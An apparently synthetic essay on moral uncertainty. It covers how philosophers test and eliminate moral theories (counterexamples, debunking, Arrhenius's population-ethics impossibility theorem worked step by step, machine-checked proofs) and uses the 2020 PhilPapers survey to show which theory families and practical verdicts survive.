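# Acting when incompatible moral theories survive elimination

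## Moral theories, elimination and the question of what is left

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which general account of right and wrong is correct. It differs from uncertainty about facts, such as whether a drug works, which a trial could settle. A doctor may know exactly what a drug does but not whether it is right to give the last dose to one patient when the same amount would save two others, and no trial will settle that. Philosophers have argued over problems of this kind since antiquity and have shown that many proposed answers fail, but they have not agreed on which of the remaining answers is true, and people still have to act in the meantime.

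### What a moral theory does

A moral theory supplies general criteria for judging whether acts are right or wrong and tries to explain what makes them so (*Moral Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). A theory's verdict is its judgement that a particular act is required, permitted or forbidden, and its explanation is its account of why.

The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a case. Malory has promised to take Chris grocery shopping. As Malory leaves the flat, Sam calls because the pipes have broken and Sam needs help right now. Malory goes to Sam and breaks the promise to Chris. Most people would say that Malory acted rightly, but they might give quite different reasons. Most of the available reasons come from four families of theory.

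Consequentialism holds that the right act is the available one that produces the most good. In its best-known form, classical utilitarianism, the good is pleasure, so Malory should help Sam if a flooded home is worse than a missed shopping trip. Indirect versions judge an act by the consequences of something connected with it, such as the general acceptance of a rule against it. *Kinds of Ethical Theories*, a guide from Southern Methodist University, names act and rule utilitarianism as the most prominent versions of consequentialism.

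Deontology judges acts by duties that do not reduce to producing the best results. Immanuel Kant's version forbids acts that fail to respect other people as rational beings. In the twentieth century, W. D. Ross recognised several duties that can conflict, such as keeping promises and helping others, and held that the right act is the one that best fits them on balance. On Ross's view, Malory had a real duty to Chris but a stronger one to Sam.

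According to virtue ethics, the right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. A kind and reliable person would presumably go to Sam and ring Chris on the way.

According to contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People in Sam's position could reasonably reject a principle that held everyone to minor promises during an emergency. Textbooks often leave out contractualism. LibreTexts' *Requirements of a Normative Moral Theory*, for example, lists three main approaches, distinguished by their focus on consequences, duty or character.

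All four families can approve of what Malory did, so the choice between them makes no practical difference here. It matters a great deal in a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson described in 1976. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. The surgeon could save all five by killing a healthy person nearby who has the right blood type. A consequentialist who counts only the number of lives saved must say that the surgeon should do it. Kantians, virtue ethicists and contractualists will normally say that the surgeon must not.

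People who accept the same moral theory can also disagree about what to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out that two utilitarians can disagree about physician-assisted suicide, perhaps because they expect different consequences from allowing it. A practical dispute may therefore have nothing to do with moral theory, and it is worth checking for this before attributing the dispute to a conflict between theories.

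A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. Consequentialists often warn against calculating consequences before every act, since the calculation takes time and people do it badly. Choosing a decision procedure is harder for someone who does not know which criterion is correct, because they cannot simply borrow one from a theory that may be false.

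### Progress by clarifying and ruling out

The obvious response is to find out which theory is true, but philosophers' record on such questions is not encouraging. The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen wrote in 2004 that philosophers agree on almost no thesis, and that if most of them do affirm one, "it is a negative thesis". One of his examples concerns knowledge, which philosophers once commonly defined as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief only by luck. Hardly anyone has since thought the simple definition is correct, but philosophers still disagree about what knowledge is.

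Chalmers, in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?*, starts from van Inwagen's remark and makes a more measured claim. Philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions, including the principles of morality, far less than physicists or mathematicians have on theirs. But they have made other gains. They understand the issues better, have found new positions, and have established many conditional claims of the form "if you hold this, you must also accept that". They have also ruled out a fair number of specific views.

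Moral theories are easier to refute than to establish. A moral theory is a general claim about all acts, so a single convincing counterexample refutes it as stated. To establish the theory, its defenders would have to show that it gets every case right and that no rival does so equally well. Here, elimination means rejecting a theory because of an argument, a counterexample or an inconsistency. A surviving theory is one that people can still hold after the known objections, often in a revised version.

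### Lewis's menu and Cartwright's unease

The metaphysician David Lewis thought that elimination was even weaker than this. In the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), quoted in Beebee's *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy* (2018), he allowed that Gettier and the logician Kurt Gödel may have refuted something conclusively. Otherwise, he wrote, "The theory survives its refutation—at a price." The price is whatever implausible consequence the theory's defenders must now accept. Lewis thought that philosophers can use argument to measure the price fairly exactly, but not to settle whether it is worth paying. He made the same point in a 1991 letter, which *David Lewis’s Place in the History of Late Analytic Philosophy* quotes, saying that wins almost never happen in philosophy because "it’s too easy to force a draw".

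Lewis concluded that philosophers should work together to find out which combinations of opinions hold up under examination, and that each of them must then settle on one. Once the well worked-out theories are available to choose from, he wrote, "philosophy is a matter of opinion".

This made Richard Cartwright, another American philosopher, uncomfortable. In the introduction to his *Philosophical Essays* (1987), he objected to the idea that philosophers end up choosing from an array of theories, none with better credentials than the rest. He did not envy anyone who had come to rest in a system, since such a person had nothing left to do but tinker and spread the word. "The thrill must be gone", he wrote. He argued that if two people seem to have reached an impasse, that only means there is more work to do, some of it on how to settle such disputes. If they really shared every consideration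 that could move the intellect and still disagreed, he doubted that their difference would be one of opinion at all.

Lewis replied by letter in 1989 that he had not meant *mere* opinion. He said that the person who is right in an impasse typically knows it. His example was Graham Priest, a logician who holds that some contradictions are true. Lewis had no hope of convincing Priest but still claimed to know that Priest was wrong. A University of Manchester page on the exchange suggests that this probably did little for Cartwright's discomfort, because on Lewis's account a theory has superior credentials only in the judgment of the person who holds it. That seems right, and it is a serious practical weakness. Priest could have made the same claim about Lewis, so the reply doesn't help an outsider decide which of them to follow.

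Beebee accepts more of the sceptical conclusion than Lewis did. She proposes that philosophers stop aiming for knowledge and adopt Lewis's common task of finding the positions that can withstand examination. Part of her argument concerns what a group can know. If one police officer has excellent evidence that a suspect lives with her mother, and another has equally good evidence that she lives with her sister, each may be entitled to a belief about where the suspect lives, but their team does not know. Similarly, consequentialists and deontologists, taken as a group, know little about the principles of morality.

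Beebee holds that it is sometimes legitimate to stop arguing and move on. *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* (Beebee 2025) goes further and treats producing philosophical works as the main role of professional researchers, so that their own beliefs matter much less. This is a sensible account of a research discipline, and it works well for a dispute such as whether holes are material objects, which Lewis and Stephanie Lewis used in a comic dialogue about philosophical haggling. It does not help the surgeon, who has to choose even if neither position has been refuted, because leaving the healthy person alone is also a choice and results in five deaths.

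### No progress, or more than it seems

Some philosophers think that even the modest view claims too much. Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where he faints in the physics class but recognises virtue ethics at once in the ethics class and raises his hand to correct the professor. Dietrich also quotes James Sterba's observation that nobody now defends Ptolemy's account of the heavens, whereas Aristotle, Kant and Mill all have living defenders who claim to have the best theory of ethics. Dietrich doesn't count new concepts and better logic as advances, because they haven't produced theories that philosophers widely regard as true.

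Dietrich has two answers to the natural objection that philosophers now know slavery is wrong. The first is that philosophers did not discover this. Activists and political leaders changed people's minds, and philosophers had to catch up. The second is that philosophers still cannot agree on *why* slavery is wrong, and he thinks explaining why was the only part that was ever their job.

The second answer is a fair complaint about philosophy, but it matters less to anyone who wants guidance. A person deciding whether to oppose slavery needs only the verdict, not the explanation, and the rival theories imply the same verdict. Because Dietrich measures progress by agreed explanations, he counts a situation as a total failure even when everyone in it knows what to do.

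His claim that there is a good philosophical argument against any belief is more troubling. If he is right, every theory faces a good argument against it, so elimination cannot sort the better theories from the worse. Lewis's talk of prices suggests a way out, since every theory may have a price but some prices may be higher than others. But somebody has to compare the prices, and Lewis expected people to go on disagreeing about that.

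Daniel Stoljar is at the other end, though Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Thinking about Progress*, class him as a moderate optimist, far less optimistic than those who think philosophers have answered all the big questions. Stoljar argues that pessimists confuse a topic with a question. Descartes and present-day philosophers share a topic, the relation of mind and body, but Descartes asked how thought relates to matter conceived as pure extension in space. Nobody now conceives of matter that way, so his question is solved, and a different question now goes by the same name.

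Coliva and Doulas, in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, are not convinced. They doubt that philosophers have all agreed to reject Descartes's assumption about matter if it was philosophical, and they credit science if it failed for empirical reasons. As Dellsén and colleagues describe Stoljar's successes, they typically consist in rejecting a claim that all facts of one kind are really facts of another kind, for instance that all facts about meaning are fixed by facts about behaviour. The optimist's best cases are therefore eliminations, the sort of result van Inwagen would predict. Much of the quarrel between Stoljar and Dietrich is about how much credit such results deserve.

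### The question, and a way to measure doubt

Someone who has to act needs to know whether ruling theories out leaves few enough, or similar enough, views to settle what to do. The credit is irrelevant to that question. A single remaining theory would settle it, as would several that implied the same verdict on the case at hand, as they do for Malory. Otherwise, the person must act while in doubt between conflicting theories, and it then helps to say how much doubt there is.

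Philosophers express degrees of belief as credences, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain thinks rain is more likely than not, but isn't certain of it. Credences in a set of rival theories must add up to 1 if exactly one of the theories is true. In *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, Nolan describes the standard rule for changing credences, which Lewis favoured for an ideally rational thinker. On learning A, the thinker sets their new credence in B equal to their old credence in B given A.

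Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in theory X, 0.3 in Y and 0.2 in Z, and then learns for certain that Z is false and nothing else. Under the rule, the credences in X and Y are divided by their sum, 0.8, so X rises to 0.625 and Y to 0.375. X is still five-thirds as probable as Y, so ruling out Z has not helped decide between them. Real cases are messier, because defenders usually answer an objection with a revised version of the theory, as Chalmers notes, and some of the credence moves to that version.

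Disagreement may itself be a reason to change one's credences. Coliva and Doulas find it compelling that people who disagree with equally able and well-informed opponents should suspend their belief or become less confident. Others think that a person who has reasoned correctly may remain as confident as before. On the first view, very high credence in any one of the four families of moral theory is hard to defend.

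Anyone who uses credences also takes a side in the argument over Lewis, because to have a credence in a theory is to think it more or less likely to be *true*. Stoljar, in *Realism v Equilibrism about Philosophy*, points out that on Beebee's view philosophers should accept their theories as parts of a coherent system, but not believe them. Accepting a theory in this way doesn't involve assigning it a probability. Stoljar argues that Lewis and Cartwright, for all their differences, both took truth to be the aim, and anyone who weighs moral theories by credence has to agree with them on that.

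The natural first step is to test the theories and see how many survive. The next is to set aside the disagreements that concern only explanations. Where verdicts still conflict, the remaining steps are to decide how much credence each surviving theory deserves and to choose a method for acting on the whole set, including a point at which to stop arguing. If a machine will make the decisions, its designers have to build that method into it.

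## Testing theories and ruling them out

Philosophers test a moral theory in four main ways. They look for contradictions in it, compare its implications for particular cases with our firm judgements about them, ask whether those judgements deserve trust, and try to prove that a set of attractive principles cannot all be true. Each test has ruled something out, but defenders of the failed theory have usually had a reply, which has usually preserved a closely related theory.

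### Contradictions

A theory contradicts itself if it implies that the same act is both required and forbidden. Suppose a theory contains two absolute duties, to keep every promise and to go to anyone in urgent need. Sam's pipes break, and Malory can't go to Sam without breaking a promise to Chris. The theory then forbids Malory to go, because of the promise, and also requires it, because of Sam's need. The theory fails as stated, and the usual repair is to follow Ross and weigh the two duties against each other.

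A single pair of conflicting duties makes every act obligatory, however absurd, under one standard interpretation of "ought". Parent and Benzmüller (2023) proved this in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, where they translated a logic of obligation into Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step. The result does not follow under another interpretation, which David Lewis proposed. Someone who believes in tragic dilemmas, where every option is wrong, can therefore keep the conflicting duties and change the logic.

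Contradictions can also be hard to see. Gödel left a set of axioms meant to prove the existence of God. Parent and Benzmüller mention that nobody noticed the axioms were inconsistent until 2013, when researchers ran them through an automatic theorem prover. A slightly different version by the logician Dana Scott avoids that contradiction. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) checks all its theorems about the argument in two separate proof programs, using code that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, helped write. In ethics, as in metaphysics, a contradiction rules out only the exact set of claims that produces it, so defenders need only change one of them.

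### Counterexamples

The best-known counterexample to utilitarianism is Thomson's surgeon, who can save five patients by killing one healthy person for their organs. The argument is that if simple utilitarianism is true, the surgeon ought to kill that person, but the surgeon ought not to, so simple utilitarianism is false.

Utilitarians can start by disputing the first premise. In a real hospital, people would probably find out about the killing, frightened people would avoid doctors, and more than five of them might die as a result. Critics then change the case so that nobody will ever find out, all five transplants are certain to work, and the victim has no family or friends. Without these side effects, simple utilitarianism again requires the killing.

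The philosopher R. M. Hare developed a more durable reply, called two-level utilitarianism. In everyday life, he argued, people should follow firm, fairly simple rules, such as never killing a patient. They should do utilitarian calculations only when they have time to think clearly, and mainly to choose the rules. A surgeon willing to kill patients whenever the numbers looked favourable would sometimes get them wrong or be tempted to fudge them. A surgeon who never considers killing a patient will do more good over a whole career. So utilitarians should want surgeons who would refuse even in the rare case where killing would be best.

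This reply leaves the criterion of rightness unchanged, so two-level utilitarians must still hold that the killing would be the better act in the doctored case, even though the best kind of surgeon would not do it. The two levels may also be hard to keep apart, because a surgeon who understands why the rule exists can see that its purpose does not apply when secrecy and success are guaranteed. Utilitarians answer that no real surgeon ever has such guarantees. That seems true of hospitals, where the surviving theory therefore has much the same practical implications as its rivals. Rule utilitarians instead make the killing wrong by changing the criterion itself, but they must then explain why someone who cares about consequences should stick to a rule when breaking it would do more good.

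Kantians have revised their theory in the same way. Kant's first formula tells people to act only on a maxim that they could will as a universal law, where a maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, uses the example of Karli, who wants money to travel and considers falsely promising her friend Jan that she will repay it. On one reading of the formula, the maxim fails because a world where everyone made false promises would have no practice of promising, so Karli's act would be inconceivable there. Murder is a counterexample to this reading because it depends on no convention, so a world full of murderers is conceivable.

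Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard have championed a second reading, under which an action fails if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose did the same. Karli's promise fails again, because Jan would not believe it. Murdering someone for money now fails too, because others would murder the killer for the money. Olson writes this version in a formal logic and uses it to derive verdicts in three cases. The derivations need factual background knowledge but no built-in list of forbidden acts.

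The repaired test also has counterexamples. In Barbara Herman's well-known example, someone plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty then. If everyone with that aim did the same, the courts would be full, yet nothing is wrong with the plan. A Kantian could describe the maxim differently, perhaps as playing whenever it is convenient, and get the right answer. But this makes the test easier to manipulate. Olson leaves the circumstances of the action out of the maxim so that people can't tailor it to get the verdict they want.

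### Doubts about the judgements

Two-level utilitarians often add that people's horror at the surgeon comes from training that suits ordinary hospitals but is no guide to bizarre cases. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It explains why people make a judgement without giving any reason to think the judgement is true.

The most developed examples come from population ethics, the study of how to rank populations that differ in size. Total utilitarians rank populations by adding up everyone's welfare. If ten billion people have excellent lives worth 100 units each, the total is one trillion. If a trillion people have lives barely worth living, at 3 units each, the total is three trillion, so total utilitarians must rank the second population higher. Total utilitarianism implies that however large and happy a population is, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely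 worth living would be better, other things being equal. Derek Parfit drew attention to this result in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and named it the repugnant conclusion.

Many philosophers took this as a strong counterexample. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, collect several reasons for distrusting the reaction:

- People have no intuitive grasp of very large numbers.
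- They may picture themselves as members of both populations, and so favour the one where they would be better off.
- They are bad at adding up many small amounts, and so may not see how a vast number of slightly good lives could be worth a great deal.
- They may imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, although by definition it is a good one.

These suspicions are reasonable, but they only show that the judgement could be mistaken. Defenders can check some of them, for instance by describing the lives more carefully and seeing whether the conclusion still seems repugnant. Debunkers also need to be selective, because someone who rejected every moral judgement with a suspicious origin would have nothing left to test theories against. Utilitarians rely on such judgements too, for example that suffering is bad.

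### An impossibility theorem, step by step

An impossibility theorem is a proof that several principles, each plausible alone, cannot all be true. It applies to all the theories at once, whereas the tests so far deal with one at a time.

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved the leading theorems of this kind in population ethics. Arrhenius (2000), in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies*, showed that if a ranking based only on welfare satisfies three reasonable conditions, it has at least one of three counter-intuitive consequences. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, considers Arrhenius's theorems the most important in the field because they use more compelling conditions than earlier results and assume less about how precisely welfare can be measured. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of six of them.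 The second of these six is simple enough to work through in full.

Let 0 stand for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, 1 to 3 for lives barely worth living, and 100 for an excellent life. The proof uses four conditions:

1. Egalitarian Dominance. Take two populations of the same size, with perfect equality inside each. The one where people are better off is better.
2. Dominance Addition. If everyone who already exists becomes better off and some extra people with lives worth living are added, the result is at least as good as before.
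3. Inequality Aversion. Take any group of people at a high level. If there are enough other people at a low level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at a given level in between.
4. Quality. Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population of people with lives barely worth living, however large. This rules out the repugnant conclusion.

Now compare these four populations.

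| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 billion people at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| Second | 10 billion people at 101 and 990 billion at 1 | 2 trillion | 2 |
| Third | 1 trillion people at 2 | 2 trillion | 2 |
| Fourth | 1 trillion people at 3 | 3 trillion | 3 |

In the second population, the original ten billion people are slightly better off, and there are 990 billion extra people whose lives are worth living. Dominance Addition implies that this population is at least as good as the first.

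In the third population everyone is at level 2. The ten billion have lost a great deal, and the 990 billion have each gained a little. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good as the second population if enough people gain. A total utilitarian needs 990 billion people to gain, and someone who gives extra weight to the worse off needs fewer, but the proof requires only that some number is enough.

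The fourth population has the same size as the third, and everyone in it is better off. By Egalitarian Dominance it is better.

So the fourth population is better than the third, which is at least as good as the second, which is at least as good as the first. The fourth is therefore better than the first, which means that a population of a trillion people with lives barely worth living is better than one of ten billion with excellent lives. The same steps work for any starting number, so they contradict Quality.

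The last inference also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Anyone who ranks populations therefore has to give up one of the four conditions or transitivity, and the main theories give up different ones.

| Theory | How it ranks populations | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
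| Total utilitarianism | By the sum of welfare | Quality |
| Average utilitarianism | By welfare per person | Dominance Addition |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | By the sum of welfare above a fixed level, such as 5, with anything below it counting against | Dominance Addition |
| A view that puts excellent lives first | By the excellent lives, with other lives only breaking ties | Inequality Aversion |

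If a theory had to satisfy every condition, every theory would be ruled out, including those nobody has thought of yet, because the proof covers all possible transitive rankings. Carlson reports that Arrhenius is inclined to conclude that no satisfactory ranking exists. In correspondence quoted in *Impossible Ethics*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested that if morality is only a tool that people use for various purposes, the best available tool might be an inconsistent one. The theorems may therefore be easier to accept for people who deny that there are independent moral facts.

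### Ways out of the theorem

Most philosophers have instead looked for the cheapest condition to give up. Each candidate has further costs.

These drawbacks arise in critical-level utilitarianism. With a critical level of 5, adding one person at −1, whose life is slightly bad, lowers the value of the population by 6. Adding two people at level 1, whose lives are worth living, lowers it by 8. The theory therefore ranks adding the one bad life above adding the two good ones. Philosophers call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) presents rankings that avoid both conclusions, but it describes the escape as superficial and discusses related undesirable conclusions, such as a reversed version of the repugnant one.

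Average utilitarians avoid Parfit's original repugnant conclusion but face a variant of it. Suppose a trillion people already exist at level 1 and nothing can change their lives. Adding ten billion people at level 100 would raise the average to about 1.98, while adding four trillion people at level 3 would raise it to 2.6. So average utilitarians must prefer to add the four trillion, whose lives are barely worth living. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that on a suitably broad definition, every candidate ranking in population economics implies some repugnant conclusion. The 2025 paper objects that the broad version may not be counter-intuitive, and that one of Spears and Budolfson's impossibility results depends on axioms that many acceptable rankings do not satisfy.

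Philosophers who put excellent lives first must reject Inequality Aversion. Thomas explains why rejecting it may be less terrible than it first sounds. The condition is attractive partly because we assume that a finite number of small steps, each worth about as much as a gram of chocolate, can turn a poor life into an excellent one. If one step were infinitely more important than the rest, it would be no surprise that gains to any number of people lower down could not make up for losing it. This explanation depends on whether such a step could exist, and it is hard to say where it would be.

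The debunking arguments also affect Inequality Aversion. It seems plausible that enough small gains would outweigh ten billion large losses, but this is also a judgement about enormous numbers and small amounts. If people are bad at such judgements, they should be less confident in this condition, as well as less confident that the repugnant conclusion is repugnant.

The philosopher Larry Temkin and others have proposed giving up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller tested this by computer on a simpler puzzle of Parfit's, the mere addition paradox. Population A consists of very happy people. A+ is the same population with some extra people whose lives are worth living but less good. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Three claims seem plausible:

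- A+ is at least as good as A.
- B is better than A+.
- A is better than B.

The result depends partly on what counts as a "best" option. If a best option must be at least as good as every alternative, the program confirmed that the three claims contradict each other whenever the underlying ranking of possible worlds is transitive. If it is enough that no alternative is better, transitivity alone produces the contradiction only when the number of possible worlds is finite. The program also found a small model in which all three claims are true without transitivity. Transitivity need not be abandoned altogether, because the claims are also consistent under the weaker requirement that no series of strict improvements leads back to its starting point. Another weakening, meant for differences too small to notice, does not remove the contradiction. Even the successful weakening has a drawback.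 A planner who accepted all three claims could move from A to A+ and then to B, approving each step, and end up with a population that the planner considers worse than the original.

Computers are useful here because people make mistakes in these proofs. Thomas found an error in Arrhenius's sixth theorem, the one Arrhenius favoured, and could repair it only by proving a slightly weaker result. Researchers can now also use computers to work out which principles in a set are compatible. Amartya Sen proved that a modest requirement of individual liberty can clash with the principle that a society should prefer whatever everyone in it prefers. *An Auditable Possibility Atlas for Social Choice* (2026) takes a small version of Sen's problem, with two people and four options, and lists which combinations of axioms can hold together. Each impossibility comes with a proof that the program Lean can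 check, and each possibility with an example that a separate program can check.

None of this settles which principle to reject. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy* points out that a proof of this kind shows that one must drop an axiom or accept the conclusion, but not which of the two to do. Checking the proof by machine removes doubts about the reasoning but not about the premises.

### How philosophers withdrew a test

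In 2021, Zuber and colleagues, 29 authors in all, proposed giving up one of the field's main tests. They agreed on three points:

1. A theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

In the statement, the authors rejected the idea that implying the repugnant conclusion is enough to disqualify a theory. They did not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and they took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. Implying it could still count against a theory.

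They also disagreed about why. Some distrust the intuition, for the reasons given above. Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments *for* the repugnant conclusion, since denying it conflicts with such plausible principles. Some think the conclusion may never matter in practice, because it requires populations of unlimited size, and theories that disagree about those may agree about every population that could really exist. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for us to assess the conclusion. Still others hold that what matters is how outcomes affect particular people. On that view, the larger population may be no worse if its members could not have had better lives.

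The statement shows that a large group of specialists with different theories can agree to stop rejecting theories for failing a particular test. It isn't a survey of the field, though. Several signatories, such as Torbjörn Tännsjö, had argued for accepting the conclusion long before, and Arrhenius did not sign. Parfit also changed his mind about the underlying reasoning. In a 2017 article that Zuber and colleagues quote, he wrote that "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

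If everyone always followed that advice, though, no counterexample would work. When plausible premises lead to an implausible conclusion, it is equally logical to accept the conclusion or to reject a premise. Philosophers therefore have to compare how sure they are of the premises with how sure they are that the conclusion is false. This comparison is part of the search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until they fit each other. Researchers have also simulated this process on computers.

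### Why the large families survive

Chalmers offers a general explanation for this pattern. A consensus premise is one that nearly everyone in a field thinks is impossible to deny or can be denied only with enormous drawbacks. A decisive argument uses only consensus premises and consensus inferences. Mathematicians and scientists have many decisive arguments for strong conclusions because they start from agreed axioms or observations. Philosophers have few, because almost any argument for a positive answer to a big philosophical question has some premise that opponents can deny without unacceptable drawbacks.

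Defenders who deny the premise often take on new commitments, some of them surprising. In the organ case, utilitarians had to say that a good surgeon would refuse to perform the better act. Chalmers describes the result as a kind of progress by elimination, in which more sophisticated versions of a view replace bad ones, and the process then repeats among the sophisticated versions. Two-level utilitarianism is one of his examples of a surviving fragment. Major families such as utilitarianism and deontology rarely disappear altogether.

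Refutations do better, as Gettier's did, but they usually rule out only a narrow claim. Thomson's case may well have refuted the claim that surgeons should kill whenever a quick count shows that doing so would save more lives, but it does not come close to refuting the claim that only consequences ultimately matter.

In science, several arguments together can often rule out a theory when no single argument can. Chalmers doubts that this works in philosophy, since people who can easily reject each argument can usually reject them all with little more difficulty. There are a few exceptions, perhaps including the rejection of the theory that people directly perceive private mental objects called sense data. I think Chalmers moves too quickly if he means that implausible results never add up in ethics. Someone who accepts the organ killing, the repugnant conclusion and a dozen similar results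 has a less attractive theory than someone who accepts only one. But there is no agreed point at which such results together rule a theory out, and a theory with many of them can still keep some low credence.

This resembles a thesis about science named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Scientists always need background assumptions to derive a prediction from a theory, so when the prediction fails they can blame an assumption and keep the theory. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed there was an unknown planet nearby, and discovered Neptune in 1846.

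The comparison fails at the next step. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers again proposed another planet, Vulcan, but they searched for it and did not find it. Einstein's general theory of relativity then explained Mercury's orbit without Vulcan, and scientists gave up the planet and stopped treating Newton's theory as exactly true. Saving both with more assumptions was still logically possible, but almost nobody thought it reasonable. According to Chalmers, scientists agree on inferences as well as evidence, and together these often rule out the revised theory too. When philosophers revise a theory to meet an objection, the revision is usually tenable by their shared standards.

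Moral theories are also hard to test because philosophers can reject moral judgements, the nearest thing they have to observations. Utilitarians do this when they argue that horror at the surgeon who kills one patient to save five is a poor guide to fanciful cases. Astronomers could adjust their assumptions about planets, but they could not easily dismiss the recorded positions of Mercury.

### Theories missing from the list

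Even if the tests were much stronger, ruling out every theory but one would support the remaining theory only if the correct theory was on the original list. In the same way, a detective who clears every suspect but one has a good case only if the culprit was among the suspects.

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen objected to inferring that the best available explanation is true, because it may be the best of a bad lot. Kyle Stanford later supported this worry with the history of science, arguing that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence of the time supported those theories just as well as the accepted ones. If this has happened often, today's theories probably have alternatives that no one has thought of yet.

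Reserving some credence for theories nobody has described can make a large difference. Suppose someone gives each of three moral theories a credence of one third, then conclusively refutes two. Their credence in the third rises to 1. If they had instead started with 0.25 in each theory and kept 0.25 for the possibility that all three are wrong, refuting the same two would raise their credence in the third to only 0.5, and it would be just as likely that the truth is something nobody has described. It is difficult to know how much credence to reserve, since one cannot examine a theory that no one has thought of.

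The history of ethics suggests that it should not be close to zero. Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), perhaps the most careful comparison of moral theories of its century, examined three main methods: egoism, common-sense morality based on intuition, and utilitarianism. A reader who refuted two of them would have been left with the third, without having considered Ross's account of conflicting duties or Scanlon's contractualism, which came later. The new positions that Chalmers counts as progress are also evidence that the earlier list was incomplete.

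We can easily make a complete list of moral theories by logic alone. For example, either the right act is always the one with the best consequences, or it is not. Refuting the first option would establish the second. But the second covers everything from Kant's ethics to theories nobody has invented, so a surgeon could not use it to decide what to do. A list of more specific theories helps more with decisions, but we have less reason to think it is complete.

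## Checking how much survives with surveys and simulations

None of the tests so far has removed a whole family of moral theories. That conclusion rests on weighing arguments, but we can check it against other evidence. A large survey shows which theories professional philosophers still accept and how much they agree about particular acts. Computer simulations show what happens when many imaginary people start from different moral judgements and each works towards a consistent view.

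### What philosophers accept

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey they ran in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, they invited all regular faculty in philosophy departments with at least four members. Elsewhere they invited only philosophers who publish in English. Everyone answered 40 main questions. Each of 60 further questions went to a random sixth of the participants, though others could also answer it.

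In one main question, people could accept or lean towards deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics, and they could pick more than one. There were 1,741 answers.

| Answer | Chose it, alone or with others | Chose it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Other | 18% | 34% |

The middle column adds up to more than 100% because about 15% of respondents combined answers. The last column counts those people as "other".

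No family has a majority, and none is close to disappearing. Contractualism was not on the list, so its supporters had to pick one of the three or write in something else. The labels are also so broad that act and rule utilitarians would both have chosen consequentialism, so we can't tell from the figures how many versions within each family philosophers have given up.

Bourget and Chalmers had run a smaller survey in 2009. The later survey covered more departments and counted answers differently, so they compare the two years only among people who chose a single view in about a hundred similar departments. In those departments, deontology fell from 25.9% to 22.5% and consequentialism from 23.6% to 21.3%, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2%. Among people who took part both times, consequentialism fell further, from 29.4% to 23.7%. Part of the decline may come from the new form, which made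 it easier to combine views. All three families of theories still had supporters after eleven more years of argument.

A theory can keep supporters even after a famous refutation. In the same survey, 24% of the 1,025 people who answered a question about knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, the definition that Gettier's examples supposedly refuted. Epistemologists favoured it less often than other philosophers did (20% against 30%, excluding "other" answers). Some respondents may have had a modified version in mind, although they could have chosen "other analysis". Even so, it is an exaggeration to say that hardly anyone still believes the simple definition.

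### Agreement about particular acts

The survey also asked practical questions, including what one should do in two well-known imaginary cases. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

| Question | Most common answer | Alternatives | Other |
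|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% | 5% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% | 7% |
| Trolley | Switch, 63% | Don't switch, 13% | 23% |
| Footbridge | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% | 22% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible, 48% | Only animal products, 26%; neither, 18% | 10% |

Philosophers agree about abortion and capital punishment far more than they agree about moral theory. Only about 18% did not call early abortion permissible, while each family of theories attracted nearly a third of respondents or more. So even if all the dissenters belonged to one family, many of its members would still accept the majority's verdict. (This assumes that the people who answered the two questions were roughly alike, since fewer answered the one on abortion.)

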